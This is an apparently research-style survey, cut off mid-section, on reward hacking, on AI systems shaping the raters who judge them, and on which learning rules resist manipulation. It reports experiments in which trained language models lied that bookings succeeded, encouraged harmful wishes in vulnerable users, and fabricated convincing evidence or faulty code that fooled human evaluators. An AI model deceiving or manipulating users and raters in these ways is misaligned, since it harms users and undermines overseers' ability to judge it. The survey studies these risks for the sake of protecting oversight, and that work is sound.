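A better reward model can prevent collapse without any steering term. Gauthier and colleagues repeated the ten-number problem using standard training and a reward model with 256 units in each layer instead of 32, and the collapse largely disappeared. Keeping every past output in the training data also brought the small reward model's policy close to the peak, but increasing the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help. Capacity matters because, in the formula, the steering term is zero if the reward model can match the correct label on everything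 the policy might write, since no output has any error left to correct.

Wolf and colleagues found that standard iterated training can improve over time. Their best method kept all the preference data and reset the policy to its starting point before each round. Over four rounds, the gap between the reward model's scores and those of the "gold" model narrowed. The first round's policies fell to negative gold scores when they drifted far from their starting point, but the fourth round's stayed positive. Larger reward models also did better. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight over-optimisation remained under every method. Policies that weren't reset between rounds did worst. They exploited the reward model again in the second round and didn't recover.

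Leaving out the steering term therefore doesn't always lead to collapse, and keeping old data and resetting the policy are simpler remedies than FPO. But the gold model's preferences never changed, so these experiments can't show what happens when an AI influences its raters.

Retraining a reward model doesn't always help, even when developers know what the policy is exploiting. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they retrained the reward model on the exploits they had discovered, the policy still found ways to exploit it. The reward model's accuracy on test data was nearly the same before retraining (78.48%) and after (78.61%), so average accuracy is a poor measure of how exploitable a reward model is. Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties for exploits as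 they appear during training. It led to better responses, but it can only penalise behaviour that the policy already shows.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the policy and its evaluator together may also lead both to settle on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop anchors them. The risk is greatest when one model both writes and judges the answers. Any change to the policy then changes the labels too, so anticipating the labels doesn't protect against errors in them.

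Gauthier and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor the steering term as a warning sign of collapse, since standard training can leave it well above zero even after the policy stops changing. A large value would mean the policy could gain by moving the reward model, but it wouldn't show whether that gain would come from better answers or misled raters.

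## Can a learning system steer the people who judge it?

Developers can estimate how training on a given answer will change a reward model, but nobody has a similar formula for a person. A system can still learn to steer people by practising on a model of how they behave, and this has worked on real people in simple games. The evidence is weaker for people who judge language models, mainly because few experiments follow the judges long enough to see whether they change.

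### Exploiting a weakness or changing a person

Suppose a rater's chance of approving an answer depends on both the answer and the rater's current state, which includes their trust and standards. A system can exploit a weakness in that state without changing it. For example, if raters mistake long answers for thorough ones, it can write long answers. Shaping, in the strict sense, occurs only when a system chooses an answer because it will change the rater's state in a way that brings more approval later.

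An experimenter can show that a person has changed by having them judge the same answer before and after using the system, and comparing them with people who used a different system. The experimenter must also show that the system's training or planning gave it credit for the change before concluding that the system was shaping them.

### Practising on a model of human learners

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained AI systems to steer people in three steps:

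1. They fitted a neural network to people's choices in an ordinary version of a task, so that it predicted how people respond to what happens to them.
2. They froze the network's weights and trained a second system, the adversary, to steer it by trial and error.
3. They tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network also followed each person's choices and gave the adversary a running summary of their history.

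| Task | Adversary's goal | People behind the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Make people prefer a target square | 484 | 157 | They chose the target 70% of the time, where 50% would be an even split |
| Go/no-go | Cause mistakes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes per person, compared with 9.5 in a random order |
| Trust game | Earn the most (MAX) or equalise earnings (FAIR) | 232 | 209 with MAX, 155 with FAIR | MAX earned more than FAIR, and FAIR left smaller gaps in earnings |

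In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just reward people for choosing the target. It put rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square. For example, some simulated learners tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. The adversary then placed a reward on the other square.

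This steering depended on an accurate model of the learner. The network fitted to people's behavior chose the target 76.4% of the time against the adversary, but only 58.1% of the time against one trained instead on Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm.

In the go/no-go task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one. The adversary chose the symbols' order without seeing anyone's responses. It placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people tended to make more mistakes anyway. This strategy mostly exploited a fixed weakness, whereas in the other two tasks the adversary changed what people later chose.

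The trust game had ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. MAX returned a lot at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. FAIR also built trust early, because it couldn't equalise earnings if people invested fewer than 5 units. If a person invested 10 units, FAIR could return 10 of the 30 it received, leaving both players with 20. People invested more with FAIR as the game went on.

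The same method therefore produced both exploitation and fairness, depending on the adversary's reward. It is less clear whether MAX also manipulated people by the working test adopted earlier. That test compares MAX with an adversary that ignores its effect on later investments. Such an adversary would return nothing, and a person who soon stopped investing would keep nearly 20 units a round. Dezfouli and colleagues instead compared MAX with random repayments.

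They presented their work as an extension of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network misclassify an image, but it is also close to opponent shaping. The adversary's reward covered the whole task, so early moves got credit for changing later choices. It trained against a network that had frozen weights but kept adapting through its internal memory, like the frozen agents in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. The trust game is the closest match, since each player's earnings depend on the other's moves. In the two-square task, the adversary controlled people's rewards directly, which an AI usually can't do with its raters.

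Later researchers have extended this approach. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes a competition that tested algorithms on 3,521 people in a similar two-choice task. One algorithm, which used no neural network, changed people's later choices by rewarding them in a regular sequence for choosing the target and pausing the sequence when they chose the other option. *Learning to Lie* (2025) tested adversarial AI assistants on 25 human teams. The assistants behaved normally for 10 rounds and then gave strategically bad advice for 15. An assistant using a machine-learned model of people lowered scores significantly below the level projected from the early rounds, while one using a hand-built psychological model did not (p = 0.12). The researchers had the assistants start honestly, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI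 would learn to build trust first.

### People against extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion, a strategy that rewards them for cooperating but takes most of the gains. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what kind of opponent they faced. Half played an extortionate program and half a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but was not designed to earn more than its partner. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. A lone defector got €0.50 and the other player got nothing.

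People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against an extortionate program and 67.7% against a generous one. Under extortion, cooperation rose from 30.3% in the first ten rounds to 39.7% in the last ten, which was not a statistically significant increase. In those last ten rounds, a third of people never cooperated, and fewer than 14% cooperated every time. With the generous program, cooperation rose from 53.0% to 76.0%. Generosity therefore changed people's later behavior far more than extortion did, though both programs followed fixed rules and did not learn.

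Refusing hurt both sides. The stronger extortion program kept three times its partner's gain over mutual defection. Its cooperation probabilities and the average earnings imply the following payoffs per round:

| | Person | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| If the person always cooperated | €0.19 | €0.37 |
| Average in the experiment | €0.13 | €0.19 |

People gave up about 6 cents a round and cost the extortioner about 18 cents. The extortioners beat their partners but earned less than the generous programs.

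Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment driven by a concern for fairness, but reciprocity may explain some of the difference. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after their partner cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. The extortion programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a person who just copied their partner would eventually get stuck in mutual defection.

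People don't always resist successfully. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reported the opposite ranking, with extortion ahead of generosity. Power also matters. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) included a treatment in which one player could have a partner replaced. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while the players with this power who didn't extort averaged 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people's extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

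In AI oversight, the developer can replace the AI, which should make extortion harder. But people can only punish unfairness that they notice, and they may respond differently to machines. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports that people held back in a bidding contest when they believed their rival was an optimising machine. One AI bidder in that experiment had learned from human play which decisions tended to earn more. It gained an average of 171 points over 30 rounds, but its median result was a loss of 85, so the average gain came from a minority of very profitable opponents. Its parameters stayed fixed, and its training credited each decision only with the result of the same round, so it exploited people's existing habits and wasn't trained to change them.

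### Training on users' approval

A language model can also learn to identify the minority of users who reward manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

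| Conversation | What the model learned to do | Effect on the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Encourage harmful wishes | Exploits a fixed liking for encouragement |
| Political questions | Agree with even extreme views | Exploits a fixed liking for agreement |
| Booking a trip | Say that a failed booking succeeded, or discourage the trip | Lying exploits a blind spot, while discouragement can change what the user does next |
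| Advice about a risky act | Leave out the risks | Makes the user more likely to go ahead, which raises later ratings |

The last case comes closest to shaping, since the reward depended on what the user did after hearing the advice. However, the researchers had programmed the simulated users to have a good experience if they took the risk, and each conversation lasted only two turns. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and didn't make the harmful behaviour noticeably worse.

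In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. When only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

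Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking.

The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, since the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can still learn to exploit mistakes that most raters share.

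### More convinced, but not more often right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for shared mistakes in real people. They trained models to answer questions about long stories or write short programs, and had people judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences.

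| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

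Wen and colleagues describe this as weakening people's ability to evaluate, but their experiment measured whether the outputs became harder to evaluate, not whether people became worse at evaluating them. No evaluator saw the same question twice, and none of their judgements went back into training. The models exploited weaknesses that people already had, which isn't shaping in the strict sense.

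### A dispute about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that faults in the training code could explain much of the earlier paper's result. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off so early that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When the critics reran the original code, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

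The critics then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

A control experiment by Chandna and colleagues weakens their claim that the missing story text alone caused the reward hacking they reproduced. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. The newer model or the new prompts may therefore have been enough to prevent it.

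In a reply published alongside the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They add that they never rewarded deception directly and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. The point about raters is reasonable, since few people could read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the story.

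The critics didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the original models misled people any less. They also left the programming result largely untested. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems too, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that effect. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to fool human evaluators when it can't do the task, though it is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

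### Do the judges themselves change?

Any change in a rater would be hard to spot because ratings are already noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, received scores across the whole scale. A model can exploit this measurement noise without changing the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that some apparent noise may reflect shifts in raters' state, including the effects of what they have recently seen. Preference datasets usually don't record what raters saw earlier, so a developer couldn't tell from the labels whether an AI had gradually lowered a rater's standards.

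*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic model increased people's trust in it and their intention to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. After three weeks in one of them, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of AI styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

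Unlike the study by Wen and colleagues, these experiments show people changing. But the researchers chose the sycophancy as a fixed condition and did not reward the models for its later effects. The results show that users can change in ways that training could reward, but not that a model learned to cause those changes.

Trained persuasion is closer to shaping because its goal is to change the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's belief. Using it to select replies made some models more persuasive to real people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to persuade Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the skill carried over to two other language models. The adversaries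 of Dezfouli and colleagues also transferred from a stand-in to new targets, but those targets were people.

More optimisation doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model to imitate persuasive examples increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on preferences between responses didn't increase it any more. The study wasn't preregistered.

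All three persuasion projects trained models to change people's beliefs about some topic, not how people judge the model itself. A direct test of shaping would run the comparison proposed earlier on two groups of raters over several weeks. Only one group's model would get credit for later effects. Both groups would score the same hidden set of answers at the start and end. If only the raters whose model got that credit became more generous towards wrong answers, the model would have shaped them.

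## Which ways of learning leave a manipulator nothing to gain?

The shapers in earlier sections succeeded by exploiting how their partners learned, so a partner with a different learning rule might have given them nothing to exploit. Game theorists know exactly which rules do this when two players repeat a one-round game with a fixed list of actions. They identify these rules using a precise notion of regret.

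### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is the amount by which the best single action, played in every round, would have beaten what the learner actually earned. The comparison assumes that the other player's moves would have stayed the same. Swap regret allows a more flexible comparison, with a separate replacement for each action, such as "whenever I played B, play C instead". If u_t(a) is what action a would have paid in round t, and a_t is the action the learner played, then

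Regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t)

Swap regret = max over f of Σ u_t(f(a_t)) − Σ u_t(a_t)

where f is a list of replacements. A six-round example shows how the two can differ.

| Rounds | A pays | B pays | C pays | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 4–6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | B |

The learner earns 6. Playing A throughout would have earned 3, B 3, and C 6, so the learner's regret is zero. But replacing B with C and leaving A alone would have earned 9, so its swap regret is 3.

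A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. A rule is no-swap-regret if the same is true of its swap regret. Every no-swap-regret rule is also no-regret, because replacing every action with C is one of the possible lists of replacements.

Such rules have to randomise, because an opponent who can predict the learner's next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1 (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). Exponential weights, a standard no-regret rule, gives each action a weight that grows by a fixed percentage for every point the action would have earned. It plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is at most about 0.02 a round.

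### How a shaper exploits running totals

Exponential weights is a mean-based rule, meaning that it favours whichever action has the best record so far. Formally, for a small parameter γ and a game of T rounds, the learner plays an action with probability at most γ once that action's running total is more than γT behind another's. With 1,000 rounds and γ at 0.01, the learner plays an action more than 10 points behind at most 1% of the time.

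Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found a game in which this habit hurts the learner. The shaper chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the shaper's payoff is listed first. Here ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But the learner's best reply to Down is Mid, and the shaper then loses 2. To find the Stackelberg value, suppose the shaper commits to playing Up with probability p and the learner replies optimally.

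| Probability of Up | Learner's best reply | Shaper's average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| From 1/2 to 1/(1 + ε) | Right | 2 − 4p, which is at most 0 |
| Above 1/(1 + ε) | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. If none of the learner's actions is redundant, the shaper can get at least about that much from any no-regret learner by playing its best fixed strategy in every round.

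Against a mean-based learner, the shaper can do better by playing Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. The next table shows the learner's running totals over 1,000 rounds, with ε = 0.1. For simplicity, we assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays next | Shaper's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
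| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 775 | −225 | −225 | 0 | Right | 450 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |

The shaper averages 0.9 points a round, and this approaches 1 as ε gets smaller. During the last 450 rounds, the learner got nothing from Right, when Mid would have given it 1 point each round. It avoided Mid because Mid's total still included the 500 points it would have lost in the first half. The small bonus ε kept the learner on Left during that half, and the shaper lost nothing while it was there.

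The learner's regret is zero, since it earned 0 and would not have earned more by playing any single action throughout. Its swap regret is 450, which is how much more it would have earned by playing Mid every time it played Right. Real mean-based rules shift between actions more gradually, but Deng and colleagues proved that the plan still works against all of them in a long enough game.

The plan depends on timing, because the game ends at round 1,000, just as Mid catches up with Right. If the game continued and the shaper kept playing Down, the learner would move to Mid, and within another 450 rounds the shaper would lose everything it had gained.

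The best plan can also be hard to find. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come within a fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner in every game. This gives learners little protection, because a shaper can profit without the best plan. Here, one switch at half-time was enough. In the first work on the subject, Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can design an auction that takes a mean-based buyer's entire gain from trade.

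### Why low swap regret caps the shaper's gain

A no-swap-regret learner holds the shaper to its Stackelberg value, V, in any game of this kind. The proof has four steps:

1. Sort the rounds into groups by the learner's action. For each action b, work out how often the shaper played each of its own actions in that group.
2. If another action would have been a much better reply to that mix, replacing b with it would have gained a lot. Low swap regret rules this out for every action the learner plays often, so b is nearly a best reply to the shaper's mix.
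3. If b is exactly a best reply, the shaper averages at most V in that group. It could have committed to the same mix from the start, and V is the most that any commitment can earn.
4. The shaper's overall average is a weighted average of the groups, so it is also at most V.

Near-best replies need a correction to the third step. Deng and colleagues' proof treats the learner's smallest possible gain from a replacement as fixed, although it could shrink as the game gets longer. Hartline's version avoids this problem by showing that

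shaper's average ≤ V + C × (swap regret per round)

where C is a constant that depends on the game.

In the three-action game, C is 2. If the shaper plays Up with probability p during the Right rounds, it averages 2 − 4p in them, exactly twice the 1 − 2p that the learner would gain by switching to Mid. The shaper never gets more than 0 when the learner plays another column. The mean-based learner had a swap regret of 0.45 a round, so the shaper could get at most 0.9 a round, which it did.

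In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) proved a similar bound for a wider set of problems. These include contracts and Bayesian persuasion, in which one player influences another by choosing what information to reveal.

The bound limits the shaper's gain, but the learner can still be harmed. In the three-action game, Down is never worse for the shaper than Up, so a naive shaper would drift towards Down. The learner would reply with Mid and earn 1 a round. A shaper with foresight can instead commit to playing Up slightly more than half the time. The learner then replies with Right and earns 0, even if it has no swap regret. This is manipulation by the working test adopted earlier, because the steering leaves the learner worse off. In this literature, "non-manipulable" means only that the shaper gains nothing by varying its play over time.

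### When ordinary regret is enough

A learner with only two actions, A and B, doesn't need a special rule to keep its swap regret low. Besides changing nothing, it has three possible lists of replacements: always play A, always play B, or exchange the two. "Always play A" changes only the rounds in which the learner played B, and "always play B" changes only the rounds in which it played A. Exchanging the actions makes both changes, so its gain is the sum of the other two. If neither of those can gain more than 5 points, the exchange can't gain more than 10. Low regret therefore implies low swap regret, and the shaper gets no more than its Stackelberg value.

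This argument fails with three actions because "always play Mid" changes the Left rounds as well as the Right rounds. In the example, always playing Mid would have gained the learner 450 points in the Right rounds and lost it 450 in the Left rounds. These cancel, so the learner's regret did not reflect its mistake.

Ordinary regret is also enough when the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, because whatever the learner secures is unavailable to the shaper. The language-model shaper trained by Garcia Segura and colleagues won almost every round of matching pennies, which is such a game, but a no-regret learner would have held it to about even over a long enough game.

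In the prisoner's dilemma, no-regret learning protects a player from extortion but also prevents lasting cooperation with a well-meaning partner. Regret is measured with the other player's moves held fixed, and against fixed moves, defecting saves a year in prison every round. A learner's regret, in years, is therefore the number of rounds in which it cooperated. A no-regret learner must stop cooperating almost entirely, even against tit-for-tat, which would have rewarded continued cooperation.

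### Building a no-swap-regret learner

Forgetting old rounds is not enough to protect a learner, even though the mean-based learner went wrong because old losses counted against Mid. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a standard rule that has low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds but is still exploitable. In a game with three actions for each player, the shaper switches actions whenever the learner has become certain of one of its own. The shaper earns about 1/2 a round, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

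A learner needs to sort its experience by what it was doing at the time. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general way to do this using any no-regret rule. In Hartline's presentation, it works as follows:

1. The learner runs one copy of the no-regret rule for each action. Copy A is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays A.
2. In each round, every copy recommends its own probabilities for all the actions.
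3. The learner finds overall probabilities such that its chance of consulting each copy equals its chance of playing that copy's action.
4. It picks an action using these probabilities and observes what every action would have paid.
5. It reports the payoffs to every copy, scaled down by the probability of consulting that copy.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Copy A recommends action A with probability 0.8, and copy B recommends it with probability 0.4. The learner should play A two-thirds of the time, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

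Each copy has low regret over its own share of the rounds, so replacing its action with any other single action can't gain much. The swap regret is the sum of these possible gains across the copies, so it is also low.

In the three-action game, most of Mid's early losses go to Left's copy because the learner is mostly playing Left. When the learner moves to Right, Right's copy has little record of those losses. It soon shows a higher payoff for Mid, and the shaper's plan fails. Over 10,000 rounds of this game, a refined version of the method with exponential weights as the underlying rule keeps swap regret below about 0.07 a round, so the shaper can average at most about 0.15.

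The learner could also predict the shaper's next move and choose its best reply to the prediction. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a learner that does this has low swap regret if its predictions are calibrated, meaning that moves it predicts with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

### Why no weaker rule will do

A simpler rule that has high swap regret would not keep a learner safe in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a rule has a swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a shaper earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value in total.

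In the constructed game, the shaper can reproduce the bad sequence, and in each round it earns half of what the learner would have gained from the best replacement. If the shaper plays a fixed strategy and the learner replies optimally, no replacement would improve the learner's average payoff, so the shaper earns at most 0. But if the shaper plays the bad sequence against the learner's actual rule, it earns half of the learner's swap regret.

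For the mean-based learner above, the construction gives the shaper a payoff of 0.5 when the shaper plays Down against Right, −0.5 when it plays Up against Right, and 0 otherwise. Playing Up and then Down gives the shaper a total of 0.5 × 450 = 225, half of the learner's swap regret. The shaper's payoffs in the Right column of Deng and colleagues' game follow the same pattern but are four times as large.

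Together, the two results show that a no-regret rule is non-manipulable exactly when it is also a no-swap-regret rule. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence for a single learner and shows that several no-swap-regret learners can still be manipulable as a group. The restriction to no-regret rules matters because a learner that always plays Left is also non-manipulable. The shaper can't gain by varying its play against a learner that never reacts, but that learner may do very badly.

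The equivalence concerns safety against every payoff the shaper might have, so a learner with high swap regret may still be safe against a particular shaper whose interests don't reward its mistakes. But a learner often doesn't know what the shaper wants. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) restates the result with the learner's payoffs fixed. For any rule with high swap regret, some payoff for the shaper makes manipulation worthwhile.

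They also point out that the size of swap regret is a poor measure of how much a shaper can gain. Measuring the learner's payoffs in cents instead of euros multiplies its swap regret by 100 but leaves the shaper's opportunities unchanged. They propose instead measuring how far the record of play is from the nearest one that a learner without swap regret could have produced.

### Where the protection is slow or incomplete

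The guarantee concerns the long run, which can be very long when the learner has little at stake. Hartline gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's better reply whenever the shaper might play Up. But when the learner plays Left against Up, it loses only ε and the shaper gets 1, so C is 1/ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner uses exponential weights, with the step size that suits 10,000 rounds and payoffs of up to 1. If the shaper always plays Up, the learner will still be playing Left about 30% of the time at the end. Over the whole game, the shaper will average about 0.40 a round, while the learner will lose only 0.004 a round. A larger step size would help, but to choose it the learner would have to know in advance how small its stakes were.

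Private information also weakens the protection. Suppose a buyer's valuation of an item changes from round to round, and only the buyer sees it. Mansour and colleagues found that even if the buyer runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each valuation, a shaper can beat its Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The four-step proof suggests why. It sorts the rounds by the learner's action, but buyers with high and low valuations may change their actions in different rounds. The shaper can then use a mix of moves suited to each kind of buyer, while a shaper that commits to a fixed strategy has to use the same mix for both.

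In games with several stages, such as poker or bargaining, a learner could treat each complete plan for the game as one action, but the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues solved both problems with a stronger condition, low profile swap regret. This measure averages the whole record of play and tests whether a learner could have produced that average by replying optimally to a mixture of fixed strategies. Keeping profile swap regret low is necessary and sufficient for non-manipulability in both kinds of game, and efficient learning rules can keep it low. However, calculating it for a given record is NP-hard, so an auditor who sees only the record may be unable to check how well the learner did, even if the learner's rule is proven to keep profile swap regret low.

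The simple theory also fails when players have budgets, because money spent in one round isn't available later. No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves, since it can't know whether to spend now or save. Fikioris and colleagues nevertheless built a learning rule that is non-manipulable in every such game, measured against a version of the Stackelberg value that accounts for budgets. It also does well whenever the shaper keeps to a fixed strategy for long periods. All of these guarantees assume that the learner finds out its own payoffs, which an overseer often can't do.

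### When being manipulable pays

Removing a shaper's reason to vary its play can also remove opportunities that would have benefited both sides. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer that pays a worker a share of a project's value if it succeeds. The employer is the shaper, and the worker learns how much effort to put in. Against a mean-based worker, the employer's best plan is to offer a fixed share for part of the game and then pay nothing. The worker keeps putting in effort for a while after the pay stops, because its running totals still include the earlier pay.

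In the first example, the employer gains at the worker's expense. The best fixed contract earns the employer 1/3 a round, and stopping the pay halfway through raises this to 5/12. The worker ends up with nothing. Two fixed contracts are equally good for the employer, and the worker would have earned 1/6 a round under the more generous one.

But Guruganesh and colleagues also proved that in some settings both sides do better than they would under the best fixed contract. The following example uses invented numbers for a project worth 120.

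| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to worker | Smallest share that makes it worthwhile | Employer earns | Worker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 25% | 3 | 10% | 27 | 0 |
| Medium | 50% | 21 | 60% | 24 | 15 |
| High | 100% | 69 | 80% | 24 | 27 |

The employer's best fixed contract is 10%, which leaves the worker with nothing. Suppose it instead offers just over 80% for 300 rounds and then nothing for 100. The worker makes a high effort while the pay lasts. When the pay stops, its running totals are about 8,100 for both high and medium effort, and 6,300 for low effort. From then on, high effort loses 69 a round and medium effort only 21, so the worker drops to medium. The total for low effort doesn't catch up with the total for medium until the last round.

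| Contract | Employer's average | Worker's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 27 | 0 |
| 80% for 300 rounds, then nothing | 33 | 15 |

A no-swap-regret worker would have stopped working soon after the pay stopped. The employer would therefore have had no reason to make the generous offer, and the worker would have been left with the 10% contract. By the working test, the changing contract isn't manipulation, because an employer that ignored the effect of pay on effort would pay nothing, and the worker would earn nothing.

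The employer also has to know when the game will end. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that the employer's guaranteed advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty about the game's length grows.

No single rule is therefore best against every opponent. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) looks for rules that no other rule improves on, meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every shaper and clearly better against some. All no-swap-regret rules pass this test. Exponential weights and similar rules fail it in some games, although the rule that improves on them isn't always a no-swap-regret rule. Infinitely many other rules also pass, and some leave room for arrangements like the 80% contract. A learner with a good idea of what the shaper wants could start from a no-swap-regret rule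 and allow some extra outcomes that would benefit both.

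## Would those guarantees protect an overseer?

The theorems about no-swap-regret learners apply to two players who repeat one fixed game many times. Each player chooses from a finite list of actions, and after every round the learner sees at least the reward from its own action. Overseers meet only some of these conditions.

| Assumption | Reward model | Rater | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | Fails, since its weights vary continuously | Holds for approve-or-reject decisions and rating scales | Possible with a fixed list of options |
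| Many rounds | Fails if each retraining is a round | Holds | Fails, with only a few training runs a year |
| Fixed preferences | Holds for its training objective but not for the labels | Doubtful, though a written standard helps | Possible within a single run |
| Payoff seen after each round | Fails, since it sees labels and not true quality | Usually fails | Partly holds, since some faults surface after release |

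### Actions, rounds and preferences

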